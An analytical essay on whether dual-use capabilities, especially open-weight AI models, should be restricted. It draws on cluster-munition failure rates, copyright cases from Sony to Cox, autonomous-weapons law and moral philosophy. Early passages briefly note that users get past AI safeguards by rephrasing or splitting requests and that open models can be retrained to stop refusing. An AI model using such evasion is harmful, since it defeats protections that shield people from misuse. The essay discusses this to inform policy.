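# In-Principle Safety and Safety in Practice as Grounds for Restricting AI Capabilities

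## Two grounds for restricting a capability

When a government or a company considers restricting a technology, the technology's defenders usually argue that people can use it safely, and its critics usually reply that people do not. Both can be right, as in the dispute over the M85, a type of submunition, or bomblet, that cluster munitions scatter over a target. Manufacturers and armies said that less than 1% of the bomblets fail to explode as designed and stay dangerous on the ground. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studied places in southern Lebanon where the bomblets had landed in the 2006 war. At the three sites with enough evidence for a firm figure, it found failure rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

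The makers were describing how the bomblet could perform, while the deminers, who clear unexploded weapons, were describing its record in use. A capability, meaning anything that a weapon, a tool or an AI model enables its users to do, has *in-principle safety* if some realistic way of using it keeps harm acceptably low. It has *deployment-practice safety* if harm stays acceptably low as its actual users use it. Deployment-practice safety is the more demanding standard. Actual use is one realistic way of using a capability, so anything safe in practice is also safe in principle, but many things are safe only in principle. In-principle safety depends heavily on what counts as realistic, and a method that works only on a test range should not count. Both definitions also leave open how much harm is acceptable, and two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that.

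Nearly all capable AI models are *dual use*, meaning that they have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example that systems able to write working software can also help to write malware. Developers respond with *safeguards*, which are measures in or around a model intended to stop harmful use. For example, they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter what users type and what the model returns. Users can still sometimes get past these safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

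How well safeguards hold depends a good deal on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can monitor use, repair a safeguard for everybody at once and withdraw access. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: more people can get them, users can customise them further, they run on the user's own hardware, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer cannot easily see what anyone does with them. A hospital with confidential records may want an open model for some of those reasons, but so may a fraudster, who can also retrain the model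 until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

### Four arguments

People who argue about a capability can appeal to what might happen or to what has happened, and either appeal can support either conclusion.

| | Permit | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to possibility | Safe use is possible | Severely harmful use is possible (the *worst-case argument*) |
| Appeal to the record | Observers have seen little harm so far (the *track-record argument*) | Actual users do too much harm |

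The defenders of the M85 argued that safe use was possible, and their opponents could cite the survey in Lebanon as evidence that it was unsafe in practice. All four arguments appear in the debate over open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appeals to the record in favour of caution, describing powerful downloadable models as "implicated in many misuse incidents". The AI company Anthropic, which opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable ones, made the worst-case argument in July 2026 that such models might let attackers weaponise a pandemic virus far faster than anyone could build defences. On the other side, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by many companies, appeals to the record by favouring protections "tied to real and demonstrated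 harms". It also appeals to possibility, warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

The two appeals to possibility are compatible, since any dual-use capability could, by definition, be used well or used to do grave damage. Neither claim includes a probability, so they do little to settle whether the capability should be restricted. A defender of the worst-case argument can answer that some harms are so large, or so hard to reverse, that even a small probability of them justifies a restriction. That is a serious answer, but anyone who gives it needs to say roughly how small a probability they mean.

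The track-record argument has a different weakness, which is that a new model may be able to do things its predecessors could not. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but reply that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That goes too far, because a long period without harm is some evidence of safety if many people used the capability and somebody was monitoring it for harm. It is much weaker evidence about a model with new capabilities, which is the case that worries them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may impose useless or harmful rules but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

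The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has separate terms for events that cause harm and events that could. In its definitions, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an "incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Collections of cases do not always keep the two separate. The 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), all involving people under 18, include cases where a child plausibly came to harm and cases where there was only a credible worst-case risk of it. Anyone who cites such a collection as a record of harm is therefore also citing some cases in which harm was only possible.

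### Counting the harm

To compare these arguments it helps to write down what they are about. A *misuse rate* is the number of harmful uses divided by the number of all uses over a stated period; the total number of uses is the denominator. (The term is a little wider than the word, since a use can do harm without anyone intending it.) *Marginal risk* is the harm that a capability adds beyond what would happen with the tools already available. In a given year:

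added harm = (uses × misuse rate × harm per misuse) − harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose people use a hypothetical AI tool 10 million times a year, one use in 10,000 is a misuse, and the average misuse costs its victim $5,000. The 1,000 misuses would cause $5 million of losses a year. If the same offenders would have caused $4 million of losses with older methods, the tool has added $1 million. Its maker could truthfully say that 99.99% of uses are harmless, even as a campaigner pointed to a thousand real victims. The same arithmetic applies to the M85 on a larger scale. About four million bomblets of all types fell on southern Lebanon, and King and colleagues point out that even a 1% failure rate would have left some 40,000 unexploded.

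Now suppose that a journalist finds the 1,000 cases but does not know how often people use the tool. If they used it 10 million times, the misuse rate is one in 10,000, but if they used it only 100,000 times, the rate is one in 100 and the tool is a hundred times as dangerous per use. Trends in the count mislead in the same way. If use grows from 10 million to 50 million the next year while the misuse rate halves, the number of misuses rises from 1,000 to 2,500, and a reader who sees only the count will conclude that the tool has become more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three quantities that a raw count of AI incidents combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

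AI as a whole may be following a trend like the invented one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that use is rising substantially faster. The incident index is rough because it mixes harms that occurred with attempts that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, so the comparison supports only the direction of the trend, not its rate. Even if the misuse rate is falling, total harm may not be. The misuse rate is the right figure for judging how careful a typical user is, but a decision to restrict a capability has to be based on total harm, because that is what the restriction might prevent.

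The average in "harm per misuse" can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose that each year there is also a 1-in-100 chance that somebody uses the invented tool to cause a $500 million loss that nobody could have caused without it. Averaged over many years, that adds $5 million a year, as much as all the ordinary misuse together. Yet a ten-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no such event, so ten quiet years are very little evidence about half of the harm. Anyone who cites the disaster has to defend the 1-in-100 estimate, because at 1 in 10,000 the same disaster would add only $50,000 a year.

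The subtraction at the end of the formula is as difficult as the multiplication. Kapoor and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate on open models. Their survey of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, found that past studies mostly did not assess it clearly. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), releasing an open model adds little risk if the model only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get, but a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow once users start modifying the model.

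Choosing a baseline for marginal risk is also difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how overall risk can rise undetected when developers measure each model against a shifting baseline. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the harm of the one before, harm ends up 63% higher, though each increase would have looked small. Marginal risk suits a decision about a single release, but it can badly mislead someone deciding how much risk to accept from all releases together.

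A decision to ban a tool should also weigh the benefits of legitimate use against the harm. The invented tool has 9,999,000 harmless uses a year. If each is worth 50 cents more to the user than the next best tool, the benefit is about $5 million. That is well above the $1 million of added harm, so a ban would do more damage than it prevented. Including the 1-in-100 disaster raises the added harm to $6 million, which makes the ban slightly better than no ban. The decision therefore depends on the probability of the disaster, which an ordinary record of use would not reveal.

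Real benefits are harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* says open-weight models allow research by people who could never afford to train a model themselves, and can be adapted for minority languages or medical notes. Some benefits are reductions in harm. Microsoft, for example, argues that network defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. And a restriction prevents misuse only by the people it constrains. Anthropic objected to a proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, arguing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

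### Three causes of harm in practice

A capability can be unsafe in practice for three quite different reasons. In *malicious use*, the user intends harm. In *careless use*, the user intends no harm but ignores instructions, sets the product up wrongly or trusts it too much. In *product failure*, the product does not work as intended even when used competently. Careless use is the easiest to overlook. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning people who adapted a model to their own purposes accidentally weakened its safeguards, and standard tests often failed to show the change.

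Researchers who classify AI incidents draw similar distinctions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a widely used scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts cases by the entity that caused the harm (a person or the AI system), whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose. Intent separates malicious use from other cases, and the entity helps to separate carelessness from product failure.

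Neither malice nor malfunction clearly dominates news coverage of AI incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents drawn from the news, puts 19.78% of them under lack of capability or robustness, 18.16% under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 11.75% under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These are shares of the incidents journalists reported, so they don't show how often AI use leads to an incident. A category can also include both causes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classes 796 of 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US securities regulator as system failures, a category that covers both systems that were attacked and systems that malfunctioned on their own.

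The cause of the harm determines which kind of safety is in doubt. Malicious and careless use count against deployment-practice safety but not in-principle safety, because better users would have done no harm. If the product fails when people use it properly, in-principle safety is in question too, and neither training nor a stricter choice of customers will restore it. In the Lebanon survey, King and colleagues counted only bomblets from shells that had opened normally. They left out those from shells that hit the ground unopened, some of them probably because a gun crew under stress had set the fuze wrongly. Their figure of roughly 10% therefore mainly reflects failures of the product itself, and failures caused by carelessness would add to it.

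## The case for permitting what can be used safely

Defenders of a dual-use capability usually begin with responsibility. If a thousand people use a tool and one of them commits fraud with it, the fraudster made that choice and the other 999 did nothing wrong. The law can punish the fraudster without a ban that punishes everybody. A ban hurts careful users most, who lose the tool's benefits despite having done no harm, and the fraudster may ignore it.

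The defenders add that people can misuse almost anything. A rule against everything with a harmful use would prohibit kitchen knives, cars and telephones, so any workable rule has to tolerate some misuse. Designs also improve. Arms makers gave some landmines a timer that destroys them after a set period, and armies began to ask for bomblets with a failure rate below 1%. A ban on an early, dangerous version of a product may prevent people from developing a safer one or discovering unforeseen uses.

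Treaty negotiators and judges have found these arguments persuasive enough to build them into the law of war and American copyright law. But both require more than the mere possibility of safe use.

### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate use

The law of war requires armies to distinguish military targets from civilians. A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowded market breaks that rule, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon because soldiers can aim it at other soldiers. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, treats the weapon and its use separately. Article 51 prohibits any attack not aimed at a specific military objective, whatever the weapon. It also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at such an objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The usual example of an inherently indiscriminate weapon is the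 V-2, a German rocket of the Second World War, which could hit a city but not a chosen building in it.

Very few weapons are that crude, and judges have sometimes considered the weapon and the circumstances together. In 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the rebel Serbs in Croatia, partly for firing Orkan rockets at Zagreb in 1995. The judges called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon because of both its design and the extreme range at which the crews had fired it. They might have reached a different conclusion if the crews had fired it from short range at an isolated airfield.

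Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 1987 commentary on the protocol, explains that the negotiators meant this more narrowly than the literal wording, which would condemn every weapon because people can use any weapon unlawfully. The reviewing state has to consider the weapon's normal or expected use, but need not foresee every possible misuse. In practice, the state's lawyers ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it and limit its effects in the operations they plan. They can also approve a weapon on conditions, such as keeping it away from towns. The United States has not ratified the protocol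 but has conducted its own weapons reviews since 1974.

"Normal or expected use" is a stricter standard than in-principle safety. An army that expects to fight in towns has to review a weapon for use in towns, even if the weapon would be harmless in a desert. Arguably, an army that knows its gun crews often set fuzes wrongly should take that into account too, and a review that did so honestly would come close to assessing deployment-practice safety.

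The test in Article 36 is a good one, but it is applied before the weapon has any record in war. The state that wants the weapon also conducts the review, although it has the strongest reason to approve the weapon. It does not have to publish the review and answers to no outside inspector.

### From video recorders to internet providers

American copyright law is more permissive. In 1976 the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to tape the studios' programmes from television. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony in *Sony v. Universal* in 1984, by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law that selling "staple" goods, which have ordinary uses as well as infringing ones, does not by itself make the seller responsible for what buyers do with them. The Court held that copying equipment "need merely be capable of substantial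 noninfringing uses" to qualify.

The majority reasoned much like defenders of dual-use tools. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of television programming. Sports leagues and religious broadcasters told the trial court that they did not object to home taping, and neither did Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than 3 million families a day. An injunction would have stopped viewers from taping those programmes too. The Court also held that recording a programme at home to watch later was "fair use", which is legal without the owner's permission. The recorder was therefore a fairly easy case, because its main use was lawful in practice as well as in principle.

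File-sharing software was a much harder case. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, and users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. The studios asked the Supreme Court to withdraw the protection of *Sony* from any product that people use "principally" to infringe. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court declined to set a percentage. It held that a company that distributes a device to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses.

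There was plenty of evidence of intent. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that copyright holders had sued, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". After *Grokster*, a distributor could still rely on a product's lawful uses as a defense, unless it had encouraged unlawful ones.

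The Supreme Court left unsettled how much lawful use a product needs. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, Justice Breyer (2005) argued in a separate opinion, joined by two colleagues, that Grokster's software passed the Sony test. He pointed out that only about 9% of Betamax recordings had been of programmes whose owners had agreed to taping, and that about 10% of the files on Grokster appeared to be lawful. He accepted that 10% might not be enough if it would never rise, but he expected lawful sharing to grow. He took "capable" to mean "a plausible, not simply a theoretical, likelihood" of lawful use. His reading protects typewriters, photocopiers and search engines, but not a descrambler for pirating television signals, even though someone could in theory use one lawfully. Three other justices thought the evidence of lawful use in *Grokster* was too thin.

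Breyer's best argument for leniency is that people know little about a new technology. The home-video rental industry developed around the video recorder, yet the Sony opinion did not mention it. Judges have no special skill in predicting such developments, and an inventor who risks damages of up to $30,000 for every work that users copy may not launch the product. This is a strong reason not to judge a capability by its first few years, at least when the harm in those years is mainly lost revenue.

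In March 2026 the Supreme Court extended the protection in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had continued to serve customers after copyright owners repeatedly reported their accounts for illegal downloading, and a jury had awarded the owners $1 billion. The Court unanimously overturned the verdict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), knowing that some customers will infringe is no longer enough for contributory liability, the doctrine at issue in all three cases. The copyright owner has to show intent by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do.

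Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to the breadth of the rule. Earlier cases had left room for other grounds of liability, such as aiding and abetting, which the majority ruled out. Sotomayor pointed out that a provider would now escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a defence of the decision, concedes this but replies that the same is true of a power company or a shop that sells network cables.

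That reply leaves out an important difference between Cox and Sony. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, so it could have stopped the infringers only by withdrawing the recorder from everyone, whereas Cox could disconnect a single account. The objection that a restriction would burden careful users is much weaker when a provider can restrict only the careless ones, although disconnecting an account may also cut off careful users in the same household or business. AI developers that release open-weight models are in roughly Sony's position, while those that run hosted models are in Cox's.

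### Could machines obey the law of war?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that such machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target. It does not panic or seek revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against coded legal rules and block any that broke them. He asked only that the machines behave better than human troops, not perfectly, and cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians.

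The legal scholar Michael Schmitt added the distinction between weapons and their use. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) he argued that an autonomous weapon is not unlawful in itself if there are places, such as a desert or the open sea, where it could comply with the law. A commander who sent the same machine into a town might well break the law, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful. Schmitt also considered proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Armies already had systematic methods for estimating civilian harm, and he thought programmers could in theory teach machines to assess military advantage as well, though probably not soon.

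Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, also legal scholars, argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They predicted that weapons would become autonomous gradually, with no obvious point at which a ban should apply. They thought that the least scrupulous states would ignore a ban, and that the others would lose weapons that might have spared civilians. They preferred national weapons reviews and standards that states would develop together over time.

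Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) answers 16 arguments against a ban on autonomous weapons. To the argument that machines could comply with the laws of war, it replies that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, depends on reading intentions from tone of voice, expression and posture. Proportionality is harder still, because the legal test is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and that depends on circumstances at the moment of attack. A commander who launches the weapon hours earlier has to rely on the manufacturer's prediction of how it will behave in situations neither of them has foreseen.

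Human Rights Watch makes a different reply to Schmitt's desert example. It argues that one can "almost always describe a hypothetical situation" in which a widely condemned weapon would be lawful, and that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a strike on a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used the munitions in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This argument concerns safety in practice, and it would hold even if Schmitt were right about the law and Arkin were right about the engineering.

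The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, has stayed largely in that defensive role since about 1980. But a single precedent cannot establish how armies will use a different weapon. Armed drones are perhaps a closer comparison, since armies want them for attack and over land. Alexander Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons are already causing daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describe only a few deployments of drones that strike on their own. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as autonomous.

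Arkin and Human Rights Watch both make uneven comparisons. Arkin compares soldiers as they actually behaved in Iraq with machines as engineers might one day build them. Human Rights Watch compares machines with human judgement at its best. It praises people's unique capacity to identify with one another, but that capacity did not prevent the abuses in Arkin's survey. A fair test would compare soldiers and machines doing the same job in the same war, with the machines under the orders that real commanders give them. It would also count the extra attacks an army makes because it no longer has to risk its own troops.

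The prediction that machines will never reliably distinguish civilians from combatants is the part of the case against autonomous weapons most likely to prove wrong. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists who favour a prohibition, warned other supporters against relying on it in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). If campaigners say that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, each improvement in target recognition weakens their case, and a good enough machine would refute it. The warning looks sound. In 2016 Human Rights Watch thought it "not credible to assume a solution will be found" to the problem of judging who is a lawful target. Today's AI models can describe what the people in a video are doing and often infer why, though they are still some way from doing so reliably in combat, where people try to deceive them.

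Rosert and Sauer would base the case on human dignity instead, arguing that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurately it does so. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell similarly argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) that law and ethics require a human being to make the decision to kill, close to the time of the killing. Better sensors cannot answer this objection. But if machines did prove better than soldiers at avoiding harm to civilians, a ban on grounds of dignity would mean more civilian deaths, and its supporters need to accept this openly.

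### The United Nations talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Their review conference in Geneva that November was to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

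On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three in the morning. The final text calls for "an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty.

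In earlier drafts, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That wording fits Schmitt's position that the law of war already deals with autonomous weapons and that states only have to apply it. Action outside the consensus rule has much wider support. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states have backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. For now, autonomous weapons are subject to the general law of war and to whatever reviews each state chooses to carry out.

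### From safe use to permission

Whether the law should permit an AI capability depends not only on whether people can use it safely, but also on who will use it, what users and makers stand to gain by being careful, and whether anyone can hold the careless accountable.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the users. Suppose that each careful use of a capability brings a benefit *b*, each harmful use does damage *d*, and a share *p* of all uses are careful. If a ban would stop both kinds of use, permission does more good than harm when

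*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, or equivalently *p* > *d* / (*b* + *d*)

In-principle safety shows that careful use is possible, but not what share of uses, *p*, will be careful. Suppose that a lawful recording is worth $1 to a viewer and an unlawful one costs the copyright owner 5 cents. Permission is then worthwhile if more than about 5% of recordings are lawful, so the 9% that Breyer counted would be more than enough. Now suppose that a harmful use of a weapon does 20 times as much damage as a careful use prevents. Permission is then worthwhile only if more than 95% of uses are careful. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a rule that suits video recorders could be disastrous for weapons. A small share of good uses can justify permitting a product if misuse does little harm, but if misuse kills people, a society needs good evidence that nearly all users will be careful.

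Whether users are careful depends partly on how much they lose by it. A Betamax owner who taped only sports lost very little by respecting copyright, but a commander whose troops are under fire may lose a great deal by keeping an autonomous weapon out of a town. Schmitt's limits would have to hold under those conditions. The weapon may also change how often its owner fights. In *Seductive Drones* (2011), O'Connell argued that drones lower the political and psychological barriers to killing. If she is right, a weapon that does less harm per strike could still do more harm in total.

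Designs are unlikely to improve unless makers also have a reason to be careful. Grokster and StreamCast made their money from advertising, which was worth more with a larger audience. Most of their audience came for copyrighted music and films, and a filter would have driven it away. Fear of liability can correct such incentives, but the rule in *Sony* deliberately reduces that fear to protect inventors, and *Cox* reduces it further. Congress had offered internet providers protection from lawsuits if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and Sotomayor argued that they now have little reason to do so. A separate doctrine still covers businesses that profit directly from infringement they could stop, but Cox was not liable under it because it charged its customers a flat monthly fee. Stronger legal protection for a product's good uses therefore makes it harder to rely on the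 maker to reduce the bad ones.

The argument that blame belongs to the misuser also depends on somebody being able to identify and penalize that person. Universal and Disney did not seek damages from the Betamax owners, and in *Grokster* the Court acknowledged that pursuing every individual infringer may be impossible. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would make the problem worse, because a machine cannot form criminal intent, the commander may not have foreseen the particular attack, and American law largely shields the government and its weapons contractors from lawsuits. Human Rights Watch probably overstates the gap, because a state remains responsible under international law for what its forces do, and a court could judge a commander's decision to knowingly send an unsuitable machine into a town. But victims would often have nobody they could realistically sue.

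Anderson and Waxman reply that it would be wrong to give up real reductions in battlefield deaths merely so that there is always a human to hold accountable. The reply is reasonable if the reductions are real. But anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that punishing misusers makes a ban unnecessary, and the case for permission then depends entirely on how well the machines perform in actual wars.

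A government has options between banning a capability and leaving it alone. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, complains that a "ban or bust" mentality hides such options for autonomous weapons, including political declarations and guidance on how existing law applies. A state could also permit the weapons only at sea, or only against missiles. These conditions would preserve many of the benefits the defenders want to protect, but only if armies keep to them when a war is going badly.

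## The case for restricting on the record of use

People who want to restrict a capability can accept that careful users would do no harm with it and still argue that a government cannot ensure that every user is careful. When a government permits a weapon, a drug or an AI model, it permits use by existing armies, patients and companies, with the training and incentives they have. If officials can predict that some of these users will do harm, that harm is an effect of their decision, just as extra deaths are an effect of raising a speed limit. A minister setting the limit should count those deaths, even though each crash may be some driver's fault.

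Cluster munitions have often been used in ways far from those originally planned. John Borrie and Rosy Cave explain in *Disarmament Forum* (2006), a journal of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that Cold War armies developed them for a "clean" battlefield, where they would break up masses of tanks crossing the German plain. That battle never took place, and in actual wars armies often fired the munitions at fixed targets or isolated vehicles with civilians nearby. The tank battle may once have been a realistic example of safe use, but by 2006 there were decades of evidence against expecting the next use to resemble it.

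The argument relies on a forecast, because the record of use is evidence about future users only to the extent that they will resemble past ones. But it does not depend on showing that users are wicked or that the capability has no good uses. The benefits to careful users still count against restriction.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a person's predictable failings affect what that person ought to do. The best-known example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), which adapted an earlier case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, and the review will come very late or never, which is the worst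 outcome. If he declines, somebody less suitable will review the book.

Jackson and Pargetter defend *actualism*, the view that an option should be judged by what would happen if the agent took it. On this view, Procrastinate should decline the review. According to *possibilism*, he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Both sides can agree that he is able to write the review and that he would not write it if he accepted. They disagree about which of those facts determines his obligation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains. A dispute over a dual-use capability often has the same form, with one side pointing to what users could do and the other to what they would do.

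Suppose a finished review is worth 10, a refusal 6 and a broken promise 0. If Procrastinate would certainly not write the review, accepting is worth 0 and he should decline. If he might write it, accepting is better only if the chance that he will is above 60%. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for permitting a capability, with the chance that he writes the review replacing the share of careful uses.

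Jackson and Pargetter also hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and then write, since that is the best of the longer courses of action open to him. He cannot do this and also decline, so he seems bound to fail in one duty. They reply that he can do everything he ought, because if he accepted and wrote, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, and so he would have had no duty to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this reply does not work for probabilities. If Procrastinate is merely very unlikely to write, he was still very unlikely to write even if he ends up writing. The essay concludes that he should simply decline, although it would be good if he accepted and then wrote.

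The standard objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own faults. Procrastinate has no duty to help because he is lazy, while a more diligent colleague in the same position would have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more extreme case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today, which seems strange because he could easily kill nobody on either day.

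Possibilism is hard to accept when the stakes are high. It would tell Procrastinate to accept a job he was certain not to do, even if a student's life depended on his answer. Christopher Woodard's *What's wrong with possibilism* adds a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. A man could board a plane but will not, and it is hard to believe that the fact that he will not board has no bearing on whether he should buy the ticket.

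### Predicting what other people will do

A regulator is usually more like the editor deciding whether to invite Procrastinate than like Procrastinate himself, and here the two theories agree. Woodard points out that possibilists assume ideal conduct only for the agent's own later choices. When the outcome depends on somebody else, they too ask what that person would in fact do. An editor who knows Procrastinate's habits should invite another reviewer, and a regulator who knows that gun crews will fire into towns should consider that when deciding whether to allow them the weapon.

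The gun crews still have a duty to avoid civilians, and a court can still punish them for breaking it. The regulator has only decided not to rely on them to fulfill it. Possibilists reason similarly about advice. The philosopher Fred Feldman, a leading possibilist, imagined a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

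The objection is strong again when officials predict their own failings. A ministry that refuses to license an AI tool because it would never get round to inspecting the licensees is behaving like Procrastinate, and should hire inspectors instead. The same is at least partly true of a government that gives up a weapon because its own army would misuse it, since it commands that army and could train it better. But a government consists of many people over many years. The minister who signs a treaty has little control over the generals of twenty years later, and is in that respect more like the editor.

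A ban is still unfair to careful users, even though actualism counts their loss, so a regulator that can restrict only careless users has good reason to do so. This makes it important to compare enough options. Jackson and Pargetter separate the question of which options to compare from the question of how to evaluate each one, and *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also emphasises this distinction.

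The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill somebody at home, and who will kill if he does not gamble. Gambling is then better than not gambling, but going to work would be better still. Similarly, a ban can misleadingly look better than no ban if "no ban" is taken to mean the worst form of permission and nobody has considered a licence.

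None of this resolves the dispute about Procrastinate himself. *Probabilism*, a 2023 paper, offers a third theory for an open future, in which there may be no settled fact about what a person would freely do. But a regulator is mostly predicting what other people will do, so it does not need to resolve the dispute before acting.

### How many people will follow the rule?

Officials who permit a capability usually attach rules to its use, so they need to estimate how many people will follow those rules. Moral philosophers face a similar question in *rule-consequentialism*, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose widespread acceptance would have the best expected results. If they assume that everybody will accept the rules, they will not include any for dealing with people who don't. Brad Hooker, the theory's best-known modern defender, therefore assumes 90% acceptance.

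Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe that figure as a compromise, high enough to preserve the idea of a morality for the whole of society and low enough to make people think about those who reject it. Michael Ridge had objected that it was arbitrary, since Hooker might as well have chosen 99%, 75% or 25%. Hooker and Fletcher answer that this matters little if the resulting rules are plausible.

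The assumed rate of careful use can matter a great deal in policy. Suppose each misuse of a weapon does 20 times as much damage as each careful use prevents. The weapon is then worth permitting only if more than about 95% of uses are careful. If the army has a rule against firing it near towns, an official who assumes that 99% of firings will follow the rule would permit the weapon, and one who assumes 90% would ban it, even if they agree about everything else.

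Ridge proposed choosing the rules that do best on average across all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply that a single freak result can distort such an average. In their example, one code scores 100 at each of three levels. Another scores 323 if everybody accepts it and −10 at the two lower levels, so it averages 101. Ridge's method selects the second code, even though it does worse unless everybody accepts it. Defenders of a dangerous capability sometimes make a similar mistake when they give great weight to how well things would go if everyone behaved.

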